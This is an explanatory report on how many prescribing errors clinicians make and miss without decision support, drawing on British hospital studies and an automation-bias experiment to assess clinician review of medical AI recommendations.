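# How many prescribing errors clinicians miss without decision support, and what this means for human oversight of AI

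## What a baseline error rate is and why a comparison without support matters

Human oversight of medical AI usually means that a clinician reviews an AI system's recommendation and approves, changes or rejects it before it affects the patient. The idea comes from engineering and is usually called "clinician in the loop" or "human in the loop". In prescribing, it leads to the claim that a prescription drafted wholly or partly by an AI system is safe because a clinician checks it. Toro-Tobon (2026) notes in *Clinician in the loop*, published in The BMJ, that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend this kind of review and approval.

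Human oversight is meant to add professional judgement, knowledge of the context and accountability, as Rattan (2025) explains in *Are humans the weakest link in clinical safety?* Rattan advises Medical Protection, an organisation that defends doctors and dentists in legal disputes, and cites its cases as evidence that clinicians err too, especially when tired or overloaded. Rattan still considers the clinician essential because current AI systems are fragile. Toro-Tobon is more doubtful, and calls it a "fragile assumption" that clinicians already short of time can look after patients and also reliably catch the errors of complex software. Abulibdeh and colleagues go further in a Lancet viewpoint, summarised by Pakenham-Walsh (2026) in *Who's really in the loop?*, and describe human review as "symbolic reassurance" more than protection. According to Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of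 medical AI beyond human in the loop*, Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen say that effective review requires a reviewer who knows the system, has time to assess its output, has the authority to challenge it and can intervene in practice.

Judging the claim for prescribing also requires a baseline, which is the measured share of wrong prescriptions that clinicians catch without help from software. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, found that participants who worked without alerts missed about half of the serious prescribing errors in their tasks. If practising clinicians perform similarly, a review step removes some errors but leaves many, and safety depends heavily on how many errors reach the reviewer.

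### From prescriber to patient

In a hospital, a doctor chooses a drug, dose, route and frequency, and enters them on a paper chart or in an electronic system. A pharmacist reviews the chart and supplies the medicine. A nurse gives the dose, and staff then monitor the patient. Elliott, Camacho and Faria (2020), in *Economic analysis of the prevalence and clinical and economic burden*, divide the use of medicines into prescribing, dispensing, administration and monitoring. Some hospitals add a transcribing step, in which someone copies the order from one record to another. Outside hospital, patients usually take the medicine themselves.

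A mistake at any of these stages is a medication error. A prescribing error is one made when deciding on or writing the prescription, such as a wrong drug, a wrong dose, a harmful interaction, or a needed medicine left out. If the doctor orders the right tablet and the pharmacist hands over the wrong box, that is a medication error but not a prescribing error.

Many researchers use a more exact definition by Dean and colleagues, which *Prevalence and Causes of Prescribing Errors* (2014), a large Scottish hospital study, adopted. Under this definition, an error occurs when a prescribing decision, or the process of writing it down, unintentionally and significantly lowers the chance of timely and effective treatment, or raises the risk of harm, compared with generally accepted practice. Ordering a drug the hospital does not stock or writing a brand name does not count as an error. "Significantly"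 and "generally accepted" leave room for judgement, so a study needs a reference standard, which is a ruling, usually by a panel of experts, on which prescriptions are wrong. Not all studies define errors the same way. *Prevalence and types of prescribing errors made by non-medical prescribers*, a 2026 plan for a systematic review, keeps Dean's definition and names differing definitions as an obstacle to combining results.

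The unit of counting matters as much as the definition. Hospital studies mostly count medication orders, where one order is one prescribed item for one patient. Elliott and colleagues similarly count opportunities for error. One medicine prescribed monthly for a year counts as twelve opportunities, as do twelve medicines on a single prescription. The same errors give a far lower rate per order than per patient. If 8% of orders contain an error and each patient has ten orders, about 57% of patients have at least one wrong order, assuming errors occur independently.

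After a doctor signs a prescription, other people do most of the checking. The Royal College of Physicians' *Supporting junior doctors in safe prescribing* (2017) describes a system that relies heavily on nurses and pharmacists to find errors before the drug is given, although the prescriber alone is responsible for the prescription. It also lists overdependence on this safety net among the causes of errors. A check can therefore change the behaviour of the person being checked, and this was true before software was introduced.

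Decision support is software that warns or advises a clinician about a prescription. The older kind raises an alert when an order conflicts with a recorded allergy, exceeds a dose limit or interacts with another drug. According to the Royal College of Physicians, clinicians override or ignore most alerts. The newest kind is a language model that comments on the whole case.

A reviewer, whether a person or a system, can make two kinds of mistake. A miss is letting through a prescription that contains an error, and the miss rate is the share of the errors present that the reviewer fails to detect. A false correction is changing or withholding a prescription that was right, so that the patient gets a worse medicine or goes without one they needed. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task, in which a person searches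 for cues that something is wrong. The cues have to be available in time, and the person has to be able to notice them. A pharmacist who cannot see a patient's kidney results, for example, cannot spot a dose that is too high for failing kidneys. A more suspicious reviewer tends to miss fewer errors but block more good prescriptions. The miss rate alone is therefore not enough to judge a reviewer, since someone who rejected every order would have a miss rate of zero.

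Automation bias is relying on automated advice, or on the absence of a warning, instead of doing one's own checking. It produces both kinds of mistake. Lyell and colleagues call it an omission error when a clinician overlooks a problem because no alert appeared, and a commission error when a clinician follows an alert that is wrong. In this report, omission errors are misses and commission errors are false corrections.

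### Three figures that all go by "human error rate"

People use the phrase "human error rate" for at least three quantities, and mixing them up leads to bad comparisons between clinicians and AI systems.

- **How often prescribers write errors.** The denominator is all the orders written.
- **How often a reviewer misses errors that are present.** The denominator is only the orders that contain an error, so the figure can be very high even on a ward where most prescriptions are fine.
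- **How many errors reach patients after every check.** This depends on the other two figures, and on how many checks there are.

Writing prescriptions and checking them are separate tasks, and a doctor who seldom writes a wrong dose may still be poor at spotting one in somebody else's order. If an AI system makes errors in 5% of the prescriptions it drafts and pharmacists miss 50% of the errors in prescriptions they review, comparing the two percentages doesn't show which is better at either task, because the first measures drafting and the second measures checking.

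The figures also come from different kinds of study. In the Scottish study, ward pharmacists reviewed the charts as usual and recorded the errors they found. This gives a count of the errors prescribers made, which is probably too low because it leaves out any the pharmacists missed. For the same reason, the pharmacists' miss rate can't be calculated from it. To measure that rate, researchers have to plant errors so that they know the full set beforehand, or have someone else independently review the same orders.

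Errors that reach patients are the hardest to count. Elliott and colleagues estimate that 237 million medication errors occur in England each year. This figure counts mistakes at any point in the process, not patients harmed, and the researchers judged 72% of the errors to have little or no potential for harm. They found very little good data linking errors to harm, partly because it is difficult to follow a patient from an error to any harm it causes. *Errors and omissions in hospital prescriptions* (2009) cites an older estimate that staff can intercept 48% of prescribing errors but only 2% of errors in giving the drug. The Royal College of Physicians writes that staff intercept most prescribing errors before they cause harm. Both could be true, because someone may notice a wrong order after the first dose but before it does any damage.

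### Errors remaining after a check

A simple relation connects the quantities:

*errors remaining = (errors written × miss rate) + false corrections introduced*

In an invented example, 80 of 1,000 medication orders contain an error. A reviewer misses 40 of those errors and wrongly changes 10 of the 920 correct orders, so 50 orders are wrong after the check. The prescribers' error rate is 8%, the reviewer's miss rate is 50%, and the error rate after the check is 5%. A report could give any of these three percentages as the human error rate.

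The reviewer caught 50% of the errors, but the number of faulty orders fell by only 37.5%, from 80 to 50, because of the false corrections. The relation also assumes that the reviewer properly corrects every detected error. It gives a missing laxative the same weight as a tenfold overdose, so a serious study would do the calculation separately for dangerous errors.

Suppose an AI system drafts the same 1,000 orders and gets 40 wrong, and a clinician who has come to trust it misses 30 of the 40 and makes no false corrections. Thirty errors remain, compared with 50 in the all-human version. This workflow would be safer because of the better drafts, even though the reviewer's miss rate has risen from 50% to 75%. If a later version of the system, or a different group of patients, raised the number of wrong drafts to 80, a reviewer with the same miss rate would miss 60, which would surprise anyone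 who had credited the earlier result to the clinician's review.

### The arms a study can have

An arm is one of the conditions that a study compares. For an AI system that advises on prescriptions, four are useful.

| Arm | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Clinician alone (the no-support condition) | How many errors does a clinician miss, and how many good orders does a clinician spoil, without decision support? |
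| AI alone | How well does the system perform with nobody checking it? |
| Clinician with correct AI advice | How much does good advice help, and how often do clinicians reject it? |
| Clinician with wrong AI advice | How often do clinicians follow a false warning, or overlook an error that the system failed to flag? |

Clinicians in the no-support condition work "alone", but they may still look things up in a drug reference, as they would on the job.

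Fraser (2026), in *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, calls for comparing AI alone, humans alone and humans with AI. Fraser sharply criticises how people talk about AI, but also warns against double standards, since a system can be useful without being infallible. The table separates the results for humans with AI by whether the advice was right or wrong, because clinicians may behave very differently in the two cases, and an average over both depends on how often the system was right in that study.

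Suppose a system flags 60 of the 80 errors in the invented batch and does not flag the other 20. The reviewer dismisses a fifth of the correct warnings, which lets 12 errors through, and, reassured by the lack of warnings, misses 14 of the 20 unflagged errors, for a total of 26. The unaided reviewer missed 40, and the system alone would have missed 20. The support therefore helped the reviewer, but, leaving false corrections aside, the two together did slightly worse than the system would have done alone. At these rates of dismissed warnings and missed errors, the reviewer gains from the system only if it flags more than 40% of the errors, and does worse with it than without it if it flags fewer.

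Experiments often produce this order, with the human-AI combination performing between the human alone and the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments from many fields that measured the human, the AI and the combination. The combination beat humans alone by 0.64 standard deviations and fell 0.23 short of whichever did better alone. In more than 95% of the systems, the human made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, which is also how clinical sign-off works. When the human was the stronger of the two, the combination tended to beat both. When the AI was stronger, adding the human tended to reduce accuracy. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise with newer, generative systems and report a similar pattern. The combination did 0.53 standard deviations better than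 humans alone and 0.35 worse than the better of the two. Only 171 of their 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, so the second figure rests on much less evidence. Results varied widely between experiments in both reviews, and neither average is a forecast for a hospital pharmacy.

One experiment in the 2024 review shows why the human-alone arm matters. The AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks, spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds. People alone scored 55% on the reviews and 81% on the birds. People working with the AI scored 69% and 90%, a gain of 14 percentage points on the reviews and 9 on the birds. Without the human-alone scores, the AI would seem to have been far more useful for identifying birds.

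The same problem arises in prescribing studies that have no clinician-alone arm. Researchers can count the errors that clinicians missed when they had AI advice, but cannot tell whether the clinicians would have missed those errors anyway. They also cannot measure automation bias, which is the difference between how often clinicians miss errors or make wrong changes with bad advice and how often they do so with no advice.

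A clinic that has run none of these study arms can still publish an agreement rate, the share of the AI system's recommendations that its reviewers accept. However, a reviewer who approves everything without reading it has a 100% agreement rate, and so does a careful reviewer working with a flawless system. To tell the two apart, someone has to give the reviewer recommendations that are known to be wrong and count how many the reviewer approves.

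## Prescribing errors counted on English hospital wards

The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, commissioned one of the largest counts of prescribing errors in English hospitals, the EQUIP study (Dornan, Ashcroft and colleagues, 2009, *An in depth investigation into causes of prescribing errors by foundation trainees*). Hospital pharmacists in north-west England checked newly written and rewritten medication orders as part of their normal work on seven selected weekdays, about a month apart, and filled in a form for each error they found. They recorded 11,077 errors in 124,260 orders, or 8.9 per 100 orders.

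Ward pharmacists in Britain read inpatient charts at least once each weekday. Soon after a patient arrives, they also carry out medicines reconciliation, which means comparing the hospital chart with what the patient was taking at home. For EQUIP, lead pharmacists from each site attended two training sessions and then trained their colleagues. Two panels, each with two clinicians and two pharmacists, reviewed the pharmacists' error reports in 17 meetings. They decided whether each report described a genuine error, what type it was and how much harm it could have done. The panels' decisions were the study's reference standard, but they covered only orders that a pharmacist had reported.

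### Why the published figures differ

EQUIP covered 20 hospital sites run by 19 NHS trusts (organisations that each run one or more public hospitals). Some accounts give the number of hospitals as 19 and others as 20.

Ashcroft, Lewis and colleagues (2015), in *Prevalence, Nature, Severity and Risk Factors for Prescribing Errors in Hospital Inpatients*, reanalysed the same 124,260 orders and reported an error rate of 8.8%. This is the share of orders with at least one error (10,986 orders), whereas the 2009 figure of 8.9% is the total number of errors divided by the number of orders. The 2015 paper counted 11,235 errors, slightly more than the 2009 count, so the 2009 method would now give 9.0%.

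For the study as a whole the difference hardly matters, but it is larger for small groups of prescribers.

| Prescriber | Orders checked (2009) | Error rate (2009) | Error rate (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year doctors | 50,016 | 8.4% | 8.6% |
| Second-year doctors | 34,781 | 10.3% | 10.2% |
| Doctors in fixed-term specialty training | 16,834 | 8.3% | 8.1% |
| Career-grade doctors below consultant | 4,395 | 6.8% | 6.4% |
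| Consultants | 3,177 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Nurses | 977 | 6.1% | 5.2% |
| Pharmacists | 179 | 0.0% | 3.2% |
| Not recorded | 13,901 | 9.9% | 9.3% |

Both publications report that first-year and second-year doctors were more than twice as likely as consultants to make a prescribing error, with odds ratios of 2.13 and 2.23 after adjustment for the stage of the hospital stay and whether the order was electronic. (The odds are the number of wrong orders divided by the number of right ones.) Before adjustment, the ratio for first-year doctors was 1.90. The 2015 counts give about 1.88, but the table in the 2009 report gives only about 1.45, so the claim of a twofold difference seems to be based on the revised data.

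The consultants' low rate also calls for caution because pharmacists recorded who wrote the order, not who made the decision. Senior doctors often tell juniors what to write on ward rounds, as Ashcroft and colleagues point out, so a consultant's error can be counted as a junior's. One first-year doctor told the EQUIP interviewers that, on a consultant's instruction, she had prescribed co-codamol, which contains codeine, to a patient with a recorded codeine allergy.

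### When errors happened and how serious they were

Pharmacists found errors in 13.4% of orders written at admission, compared with 7.6% of new orders written later in the stay, 6.4% of discharge orders and 3.9% of orders copied onto a fresh chart. After adjustment, the odds of an error were 70% higher at admission than later in the stay. Leaving out a medicine when the patient was admitted was the most common error, at about 30% of the total. Doses that were too low made up 11%, and doses that were too high 9%. A checker who sees only the hospital chart can't spot most of these omissions, because the evidence is in the general practitioner's records or the patient's own medicines.

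The panels rated about 40% of the errors as minor, 53% as significant, and 7.2% as either serious (607 errors) or potentially lethal (193 errors). These ratings describe the harm an error could have done if it had reached the patient, not observed harm.

Severity did not differ significantly between grades of prescriber. Serious or potentially lethal errors made up 11.5% of consultants' errors and 7.4% of first-year doctors' errors, but the consultants' figure rests on only 18 errors. The 2015 data give about 5.6 serious errors per 1,000 orders for consultants and 6.5 for first-year doctors. This gap is much narrower than the gap in errors of all kinds, so having a senior doctor write the order offers less protection against serious errors than the overall error rates suggest.

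### Other British counts

*Prevalence and Causes of Prescribing Errors*, the Scottish study known as PROTECT, used much the same method as EQUIP. For one week a month over 14 months, starting in March 2010, ward pharmacists recorded the errors they found. They identified 3,364 in 44,726 prescribed items, a rate of 7.5%. As in EQUIP, second-year doctors had a higher error rate (8.6%) than first-year doctors (7.4%), and consultants had a lower rate than both (6.3%). The rate was 9.3% in teaching hospitals and 5.3% in district general hospitals, but the study can't show whether doctors in teaching hospitals make more errors or pharmacists there find more of them.

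*Cross-sectional study of prescribing errors in patients admitted to nine hospitals* (Seden, Kirkham and colleagues, 2013) reported the highest error rate per item, 10.9%. Pharmacists found at least one error on 43.8% of 4,238 prescriptions, each covering everything on a patient's inpatient chart or discharge list. The average prescription had 6.3 items, and each extra item raised the odds of an error by 14%. Unlike EQUIP, this study found no significant difference between grades of prescriber after adjustment, though it included only 142 prescriptions written by consultants.

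Pharmacists in the nine hospitals also tended to report too much and to rate errors too severely. The research team threw out 143 reports that were not prescribing errors and changed the severity of 724, mostly downwards. The team also gave pharmacists six sample prescriptions containing 14 known errors. The pharmacists matched the team's category about 75% of the time and its severity rating 47% of the time. This exercise measured agreement on classification, and the published results do not include the share of errors the pharmacists missed.

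Studies in general practice need a different method because no ward pharmacist reads the prescriptions each day. In the PRACtICe study (Avery, Serumaga and colleagues, 2013), four pharmacists reviewed a year of records for a random 2% of patients at 15 English practices, and a panel ruled on each possible error. Of 6,048 prescription items, 4.1% had a prescribing error, and 4.9% had either a prescribing error or a monitoring error, such as a missed blood test for a drug that requires one. Eleven items, or 0.2%, had a severe error.

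| Study | How staff found errors | Rate per item | Rate per chart or patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EQUIP, by Dornan and colleagues | Routine ward checks | 8.9% of 124,260 orders | Not given |
| PROTECT, in *Prevalence and Causes of Prescribing Errors* | Routine ward checks | 7.5% of 44,726 items | 36.1% of 4,710 charts |
| Nine hospitals, by Seden and colleagues | Routine ward checks | 10.9% of items | 43.8% of 4,238 prescriptions |
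| PRACtICe, by Avery and colleagues | Later review of records | 4.1% of 6,048 items | About 1 in 8 of 1,777 patients, including monitoring errors |

The one-in-eight-patients figure comes from the General Medical Council's *Investigating the prevalence and causes of prescribing errors in general practice* (2012), the full report of the PRACtICe study.

All four studies used Dean's definition of a prescribing error, which makes them more comparable than most. But general practitioners prescribe different medicines to patients who are usually less ill, and PRACtICe counted a repeated prescription only once, so the lower rate in general practice does not show that general practitioners are more careful than hospital doctors. The PRACtICe panel also put 427 items into a separate category of "suboptimal prescribing" and left them out of the error rate. A stricter panel could have produced a considerably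 higher rate from the same records.

### From paper charts to electronic prescribing

These counts are old. The EQUIP team piloted its forms in January 2008, and PROTECT and PRACtICe both finished collecting data in 2011. No count on a similar scale from 2025 or 2026 appears to have replaced them. *Mapping the prevalence and nature of drug related problems among hospitalised children* reviewed British research up to April 2019 and found a median prescribing error rate of 6.5% across 16 studies, but some of that research may be at least as old as EQUIP.

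Only three of the 20 EQUIP hospitals used electronic prescribing at any stage of a patient's stay. *The Use and Functionality of Electronic Prescribing Systems* (Ahmed, McLeod and colleagues, 2013), a later survey, reported that it had become common in English hospitals, though often only in some clinical areas or for some types of prescribing.

An electronic form can refuse an order that has no dose or no signature. Seden and colleagues judged that electronic prescribing could eliminate the kinds of error that made up 11.9% of their total, and that alerts and required fields could reduce the kinds that made up another 12.5%. Prescribers can override many of these safeguards, however. In EQUIP, electronic orders had only 12% lower odds of containing an error than handwritten ones, and the errors in them were no less likely to be serious.

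Electronic systems also create errors of their own. *Medication errors with electronic prescribing (eP)* describes an English district general hospital about two years after it introduced such a system. Researchers reviewed clinical records and interviewed people about errors. Two kinds of prescribing error came up only in the interviews: choosing the wrong item from a menu and opening the wrong patient's record. One error in giving drugs, the omission of doses ordered once only or as required, also came up only in the interviews. A wrong menu choice can produce a complete and legible order, which may be why someone reading the records would not recognise the mistake.

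The 8.9% EQUIP figure is therefore useful as a rough guide to how often doctors make errors when prescribing on paper charts with no alerts, which is close to prescribing without decision support. A hospital testing an AI system in 2026 shouldn't treat it as its current error rate. The figure also doesn't directly measure how well an unaided reviewer catches errors.

### Errors that the pharmacists did not record

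The main weakness of the three hospital counts is that they leave out errors that pharmacists missed, or corrected without filling in the form. Both Ashcroft and colleagues and Seden and colleagues acknowledge that their rates may be too low for this reason. Expert panels can remove false reports but cannot add missed errors. The result is a floor, and the distance between it and the true rate depends on how much the pharmacists noticed:

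*recorded error rate = true error rate × share of errors that checkers notice and record*

The true error rate was about 9.9% if EQUIP's pharmacists recorded 90% of the errors, and 17.8% if they recorded half. The study has no data for choosing between these figures.

A much smaller study by Dean Franklin, Birch and colleagues (2009), *Methodological variability in detecting prescribing errors when evaluating computerised physician order entry*, shows how large the gap can be. It applied four detection methods to the same patients on one surgical ward of a British teaching hospital. The ward pharmacist recorded errors during normal work. Researchers later reviewed the health records, and also applied a trigger tool, which is a list of clues that an error may have occurred. The fourth method was to count the errors that staff reported voluntarily. The study covered four weeks before the ward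 introduced electronic prescribing and four weeks afterwards.

| Errors found by | Before electronic prescribing (93 patients) | After (114 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Ward pharmacist | 48 | 30 |
| Later record review | 93 | 105 |
| Trigger tool | 0 | 2 |
| Staff reports | 1 | 1 |
| All methods, each error counted once | 135 | 127 |

In the first period, the four methods detected 135 different errors a total of 142 times, so at most seven errors were found by more than one method. The pharmacist recorded 36% of the known errors, and the record review found 69%. The pharmacist's findings alone would have put the error rate at about 3.8% of orders, compared with 10.7% for all four methods combined.

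Even the combined figure of 135 errors is probably incomplete, because the pharmacist and the record review had only seven errors in common. Ecologists estimate an animal population by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times. The same calculation here gives about 640 errors in roughly 1,260 orders, which is hardly believable. It assumes that the two methods find errors independently, but on this ward each mostly found errors that the other did not, so the calculation can't supply a true total.

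The study also does not show that ward pharmacists miss 64% of errors. It covered a single ward, and the pharmacist may have corrected some errors without recording them. The record reviewers worked afterwards and may have had information that was not available at the time. If EQUIP's pharmacists had also recorded only 36% of errors, the true error rate there would have been about 25%, but one surgical ward is not enough evidence to correct a study of 20 hospitals.

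The choice of method also affected how useful electronic prescribing appeared to be. It reduced the risk of an error by 50% according to the pharmacist's data, 12% according to the record review, and 26% according to all four methods combined. The pharmacist found 36% of the known errors before electronic prescribing but only 24% afterwards, so part of the apparent 50% reduction arose because the pharmacist missed a larger share of the errors. An evaluation of AI decision support could go wrong in the same way if it relied on the number of errors that reviewers report, since that number could fall because prescriptions had improved or because reviewers had become less observant.

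### How many errors were intercepted

The General Medical Council's *Causes of prescribing errors by foundation trainees*, a summary of EQUIP, states that "almost all" errors were intercepted and corrected before reaching patients. It credits nurses, senior doctors and pharmacists with this. Dornan and colleagues make a similar claim in their summary but name only pharmacists. For the errors counted, the claim is almost true by definition, since a pharmacist found every one.

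The evidence about nurses and senior doctors comes from interviews with 30 first-year doctors in a different part of the project. One doctor on a respiratory ward had prescribed the wrong dose of a mucus-loosening drug several times, and the nurses had alerted her each time. Another recalled a patient who received the same drug twice because the nurses gave both doses. The interviews show that these checks exist and sometimes fail, but they don't measure how often this happens.

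To know what share of errors the staff intercepted, the researchers would have needed two numbers:

*share intercepted = errors intercepted ÷ (errors intercepted + errors that got through)*

EQUIP supplies at best the number of errors that staff intercepted, not the number they missed. Suppose that pharmacists stopped all 11,077 recorded errors in time. Staff would then have intercepted 99% of errors if another 100 got past everyone, but only half if another 11,077 did. The forms would look the same in both cases.

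The study's data on harm can't settle the question either, because pharmacists rarely completed the form's section on actual harm to patients and the team could not analyse the answers. Dornan and colleagues nevertheless refer to a "lack of adverse drug events" as a sign of a well-developed safety net, which is a weak inference when so little about harm was recorded.

Pharmacists could also find an error too late to prevent a wrong or missed dose. They collected data between 8:30 and 17:00 on weekdays and included orders written before they arrived. A patient whose regular medicine was left off the chart in the evening could miss a dose before anyone checked. For *Prescribing errors in hospital inpatients*, Franklin, Reynolds and colleagues (2011) therefore asked ward pharmacists in three NHS organisations to count how many wrong doses were given, or right ones omitted, before each error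 was corrected.

In PROTECT's survey of junior doctors, 508 described a prescribing error they had made, and only 64.6% of those errors had not reached the patient. This figure is less reassuring, but it is no better as an estimate of how many errors get through. About a third of the doctors invited took part, and they probably remembered errors with consequences more readily than ones a pharmacist had quietly fixed. They also could not describe errors that nobody had pointed out to them.

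One EQUIP interviewee came close to never discovering an error of that kind. On an orthopaedic ward, he routinely prescribed simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, with macrolide antibiotics, a combination that can cause severe muscle breakdown. He knew that the drugs interacted, but everyone around him prescribed them together. He thought that nobody there had noticed the mistake, including the pharmacists. He learned that it was one only when he moved to another ward and a pharmacist objected.

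Dornan and colleagues concluded from the interviews that errors caused by applying the wrong rule, or failing to apply the right one, were the most likely to go undetected. A reviewer who follows the same mistaken rule has no reason to object, and the order is then counted as correct in an audit. Experiments with planted errors avoid this problem.

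## Medical students prescribing with no alerts, correct alerts and wrong alerts

Lyell and colleagues planted errors in prescribing tasks for 120 medical students in Australia to measure how many the students missed. They compared how the students prescribed with no alerts, correct alerts and wrong alerts.

### How the experiment worked

The students were in the last two years of their degree and would soon start work as junior doctors. Most would have had training in safe prescribing, but only seven reported any training in electronic prescribing systems. Just over half rated their knowledge of medicines as "fair". The students had answered advertisements and received two cinema vouchers and a certificate for taking part.

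Each student worked through nine scenarios on a simulated prescribing system. Each scenario gave a short patient history and a list of medicines to prescribe, a task junior doctors often do when a patient is admitted to hospital. Only one medicine on each list was dangerous for that patient. A pharmacist rated the nine planted errors on the severity scale from the EQUIP study and judged one potentially lethal, five serious and three significant. These errors were therefore much more severe than most of those EQUIP counted.

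The students had to prescribe everything on the list except medicines they believed to be wrong. They caught the error if they left out the dangerous medicine or corrected it with a lower dose, and missed it if they prescribed the medicine as listed. The task was closer to reviewing than to ordinary prescribing, because somebody else had chosen the medicines.

The software behaved in one of three ways:

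- **No support.** The software checked nothing. The researchers told the students so and advised them to use the built-in drug reference.
- **Correct alerts.** An alert appeared when the student entered the dangerous medicine, and at no other time.
- **Wrong alerts.** No alert appeared for the dangerous medicine, but one appeared for a safe medicine on the same list.

When an alert appeared, the student had to remove the medicine or type a reason for overriding the alert. Students could consult the Australian Medicines Handbook in all three conditions, and each alert linked to the relevant entry. The researchers said that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and told students to always double-check and to trust the handbook if it disagreed with an alert.

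The scenarios had three levels of complexity. Simple ones listed three medicines, and complex ones listed eight, with more symptoms, test results and allergies. The third level used simple scenarios, but the software interrupted the student, who had to find and remember three facts and calculate a dose before going on.

Every student did nine scenarios, one for each combination of three kinds of support and three levels of complexity. Scenarios were randomly assigned to combinations so that an unusually hard case would not always appear with the same kind of alert. Whether a student did the no-support scenarios first or last was also random.

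The interruption appeared only while a student was viewing drug information, so it never appeared in 62 of the 1,080 scenarios. Lyell and colleagues excluded those 62, which left 1,018.

### Missed errors and withheld medicines

| | No support | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios analysed | 324 | 338 | 356 |
| Dangerous medicine missed | 159 (49.1%) | 28 (8.3%) | 277 (77.8%) |
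| Safe medicine wrongly withheld | 24 (7.4%) | 18 (5.3%) | 229 (64.3%) |
| All errors in the finished prescriptions | 320 | 132 | 597 |

With no support, the students missed about half of the planted errors, even though they could look up every drug and knew that nothing was checking their work. With correct alerts, they missed one in twelve. When the software flagged a safe medicine instead of the dangerous one, they missed more than three-quarters of the errors and withheld the safe medicine in nearly two-thirds of scenarios.

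In the 28 misses with correct alerts, students read the warning and overrode it. To justify the override, they often named the condition the medicine was meant to treat or wrote that the patient already took it ("patient usual dose"). Students who rightly overrode wrong alerts more often cited the drug reference, but some gave the same kinds of reason. A patient's usual dose is weak evidence of whether an alert is correct, so some of the correct overrides may have been lucky.

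The false-correction rate of 7.4% covers only one designated safe medicine per scenario. Students with no support also left out 75 other medicines that the patients needed and introduced 62 further mistakes, mostly wrong doses. Many of the mistakes students introduced were slips in copying from the list.

The 324 scenarios began with 324 planted errors. Working unaided, the students caught 165 of them but added 161 new ones, so the finished prescriptions contained 320 errors, almost as many as at the start. This total understates how much the students helped, because the planted errors were dangerous and many of the new ones were probably minor. But a hospital whose staff retype orders while checking them should also count the errors that retyping adds.

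Lyell and colleagues found that students missed 116 wrong-drug errors with wrong alerts, compared with 57 with no support, and 60 interactions, compared with 28. Missed dose errors rose less, from 55 to 72. Students may have needed less prompting to check a dose. The paper does not test this difference, and with only nine planted errors it could reflect the particular cases.

### Percentage points and relative changes

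According to the paper's abstract, correct alerts reduced omission errors by 38.3% in simple scenarios. This is a fall of 38.3 percentage points, from a miss rate of 45.8% to 7.5%, which is a relative fall of 84%. If 38.3% were the relative change, students with correct alerts would still have missed about 28% of the errors.

The figures for wrong alerts are also percentage-point differences. The "33.3%" increase in omission errors is the rise from 45.8% to 79.2%. The 65.8% given for commission errors in simple scenarios is the rise from 3.3% without support to 69.2% with wrong alerts, though the abstract words it as though it were the rate.

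Lyell and colleagues report that correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8% and that wrong alerts increased them by 86.6%. These percentages are based on total errors of every kind, which were 320 with no alerts, 132 with correct alerts and 597 with wrong alerts. They do not adjust for the different numbers of scenarios that remained after exclusions. Per scenario analysed, errors fell by about 60% with correct alerts and rose by about 70% with wrong alerts, so the published increase somewhat overstates the effect of wrong alerts.

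The total also combines two kinds of error that correct alerts affected differently. Correct alerts reduced the miss rate by 83% but made no statistically significant difference to false corrections, which were already rare. *Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare* incorrectly cites the experiment as evidence that correct alerts reduced both omission and commission errors by 58.8%.

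### Why the no-support condition matters

If Lyell and colleagues had tested only correct and wrong alerts, they would have found miss rates of 8.3% and 77.8%, but could not have told how much of the 69.5-percentage-point gap arose because correct alerts helped and how much because wrong alerts harmed.

The results with correct alerts and with wrong alerts are hard to interpret without knowing how many errors students missed unaided. If they missed only 10% unaided, correct alerts would be almost useless and wrong alerts would account for nearly all the misses. If they missed 75%, wrong alerts would do hardly any harm, and the large gap between the two results would reflect how badly the students needed help.

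With no alerts, the students missed 49.1% of prescribing errors. Correct alerts lowered that rate by about 41 percentage points, and wrong alerts raised it by about 29, to 77.8%. Automation bias was therefore large, but students would have missed most of those errors without any software. By contrast, wrong alerts caused nearly all of the false corrections. Students withheld the safe medicine in 64.3% of scenarios with wrong alerts and 7.4% with none.

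*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the results show that the advice swayed the readers but not how many of the same images they would have misread without it.

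Bad advice can also cause almost all of the errors people make when they receive it. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) reports an experiment in which people sorted images by their proportions of dark and light cells. On the images where the simulated AI was wrong, two groups who saw its recommendations made errors 32% and 35% of the time, while a group working unaided made errors 4% of the time. Without the unaided group, a reader could have attributed the errors to hard images. In the prescribing experiment, by contrast, students made many errors even without alerts.

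### How many errors the software has to flag

The three miss rates allow a rough estimate of how good an alert system must be before it helps. Let *q* be the share of errors that the system correctly flags. Students miss 8.3% of flagged errors and 77.8% of unflagged ones, so their overall miss rate is:

*miss rate with support = 0.083q + 0.778(1 − q)*

This equals the unaided rate of 0.491 when *q* is about 0.41. A system should therefore reduce misses if it flags more than 41% of the errors and increase them if it flags fewer. The threshold ranges from about 35% in interrupted scenarios to 47% in simple ones.

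In the experiment, *q* was close to one half, because each student saw correct alerts in three scenarios and wrong alerts in three. Across all the scenarios with support, students missed 43.9% of the errors, about five percentage points fewer than with no support. That overall rate combines miss rates of 8% when the software was right and 78% when it was wrong.

Multiplying the miss rates of software and a human reviewer, a common way to estimate how many errors get past both, can give too low a figure. Suppose that a system fails to flag 10% of errors and that a clinician working alone misses 49%. If the two checks were independent, and clinicians always acted on correct alerts, about 5% of the errors would get past both. With the students' measured behaviour, the same formula gives about 15%, three times as many. Half of these are errors that the software flagged and students prescribed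 anyway, and the rest are errors that neither caught. The combination still lets through far fewer errors than a student working alone.

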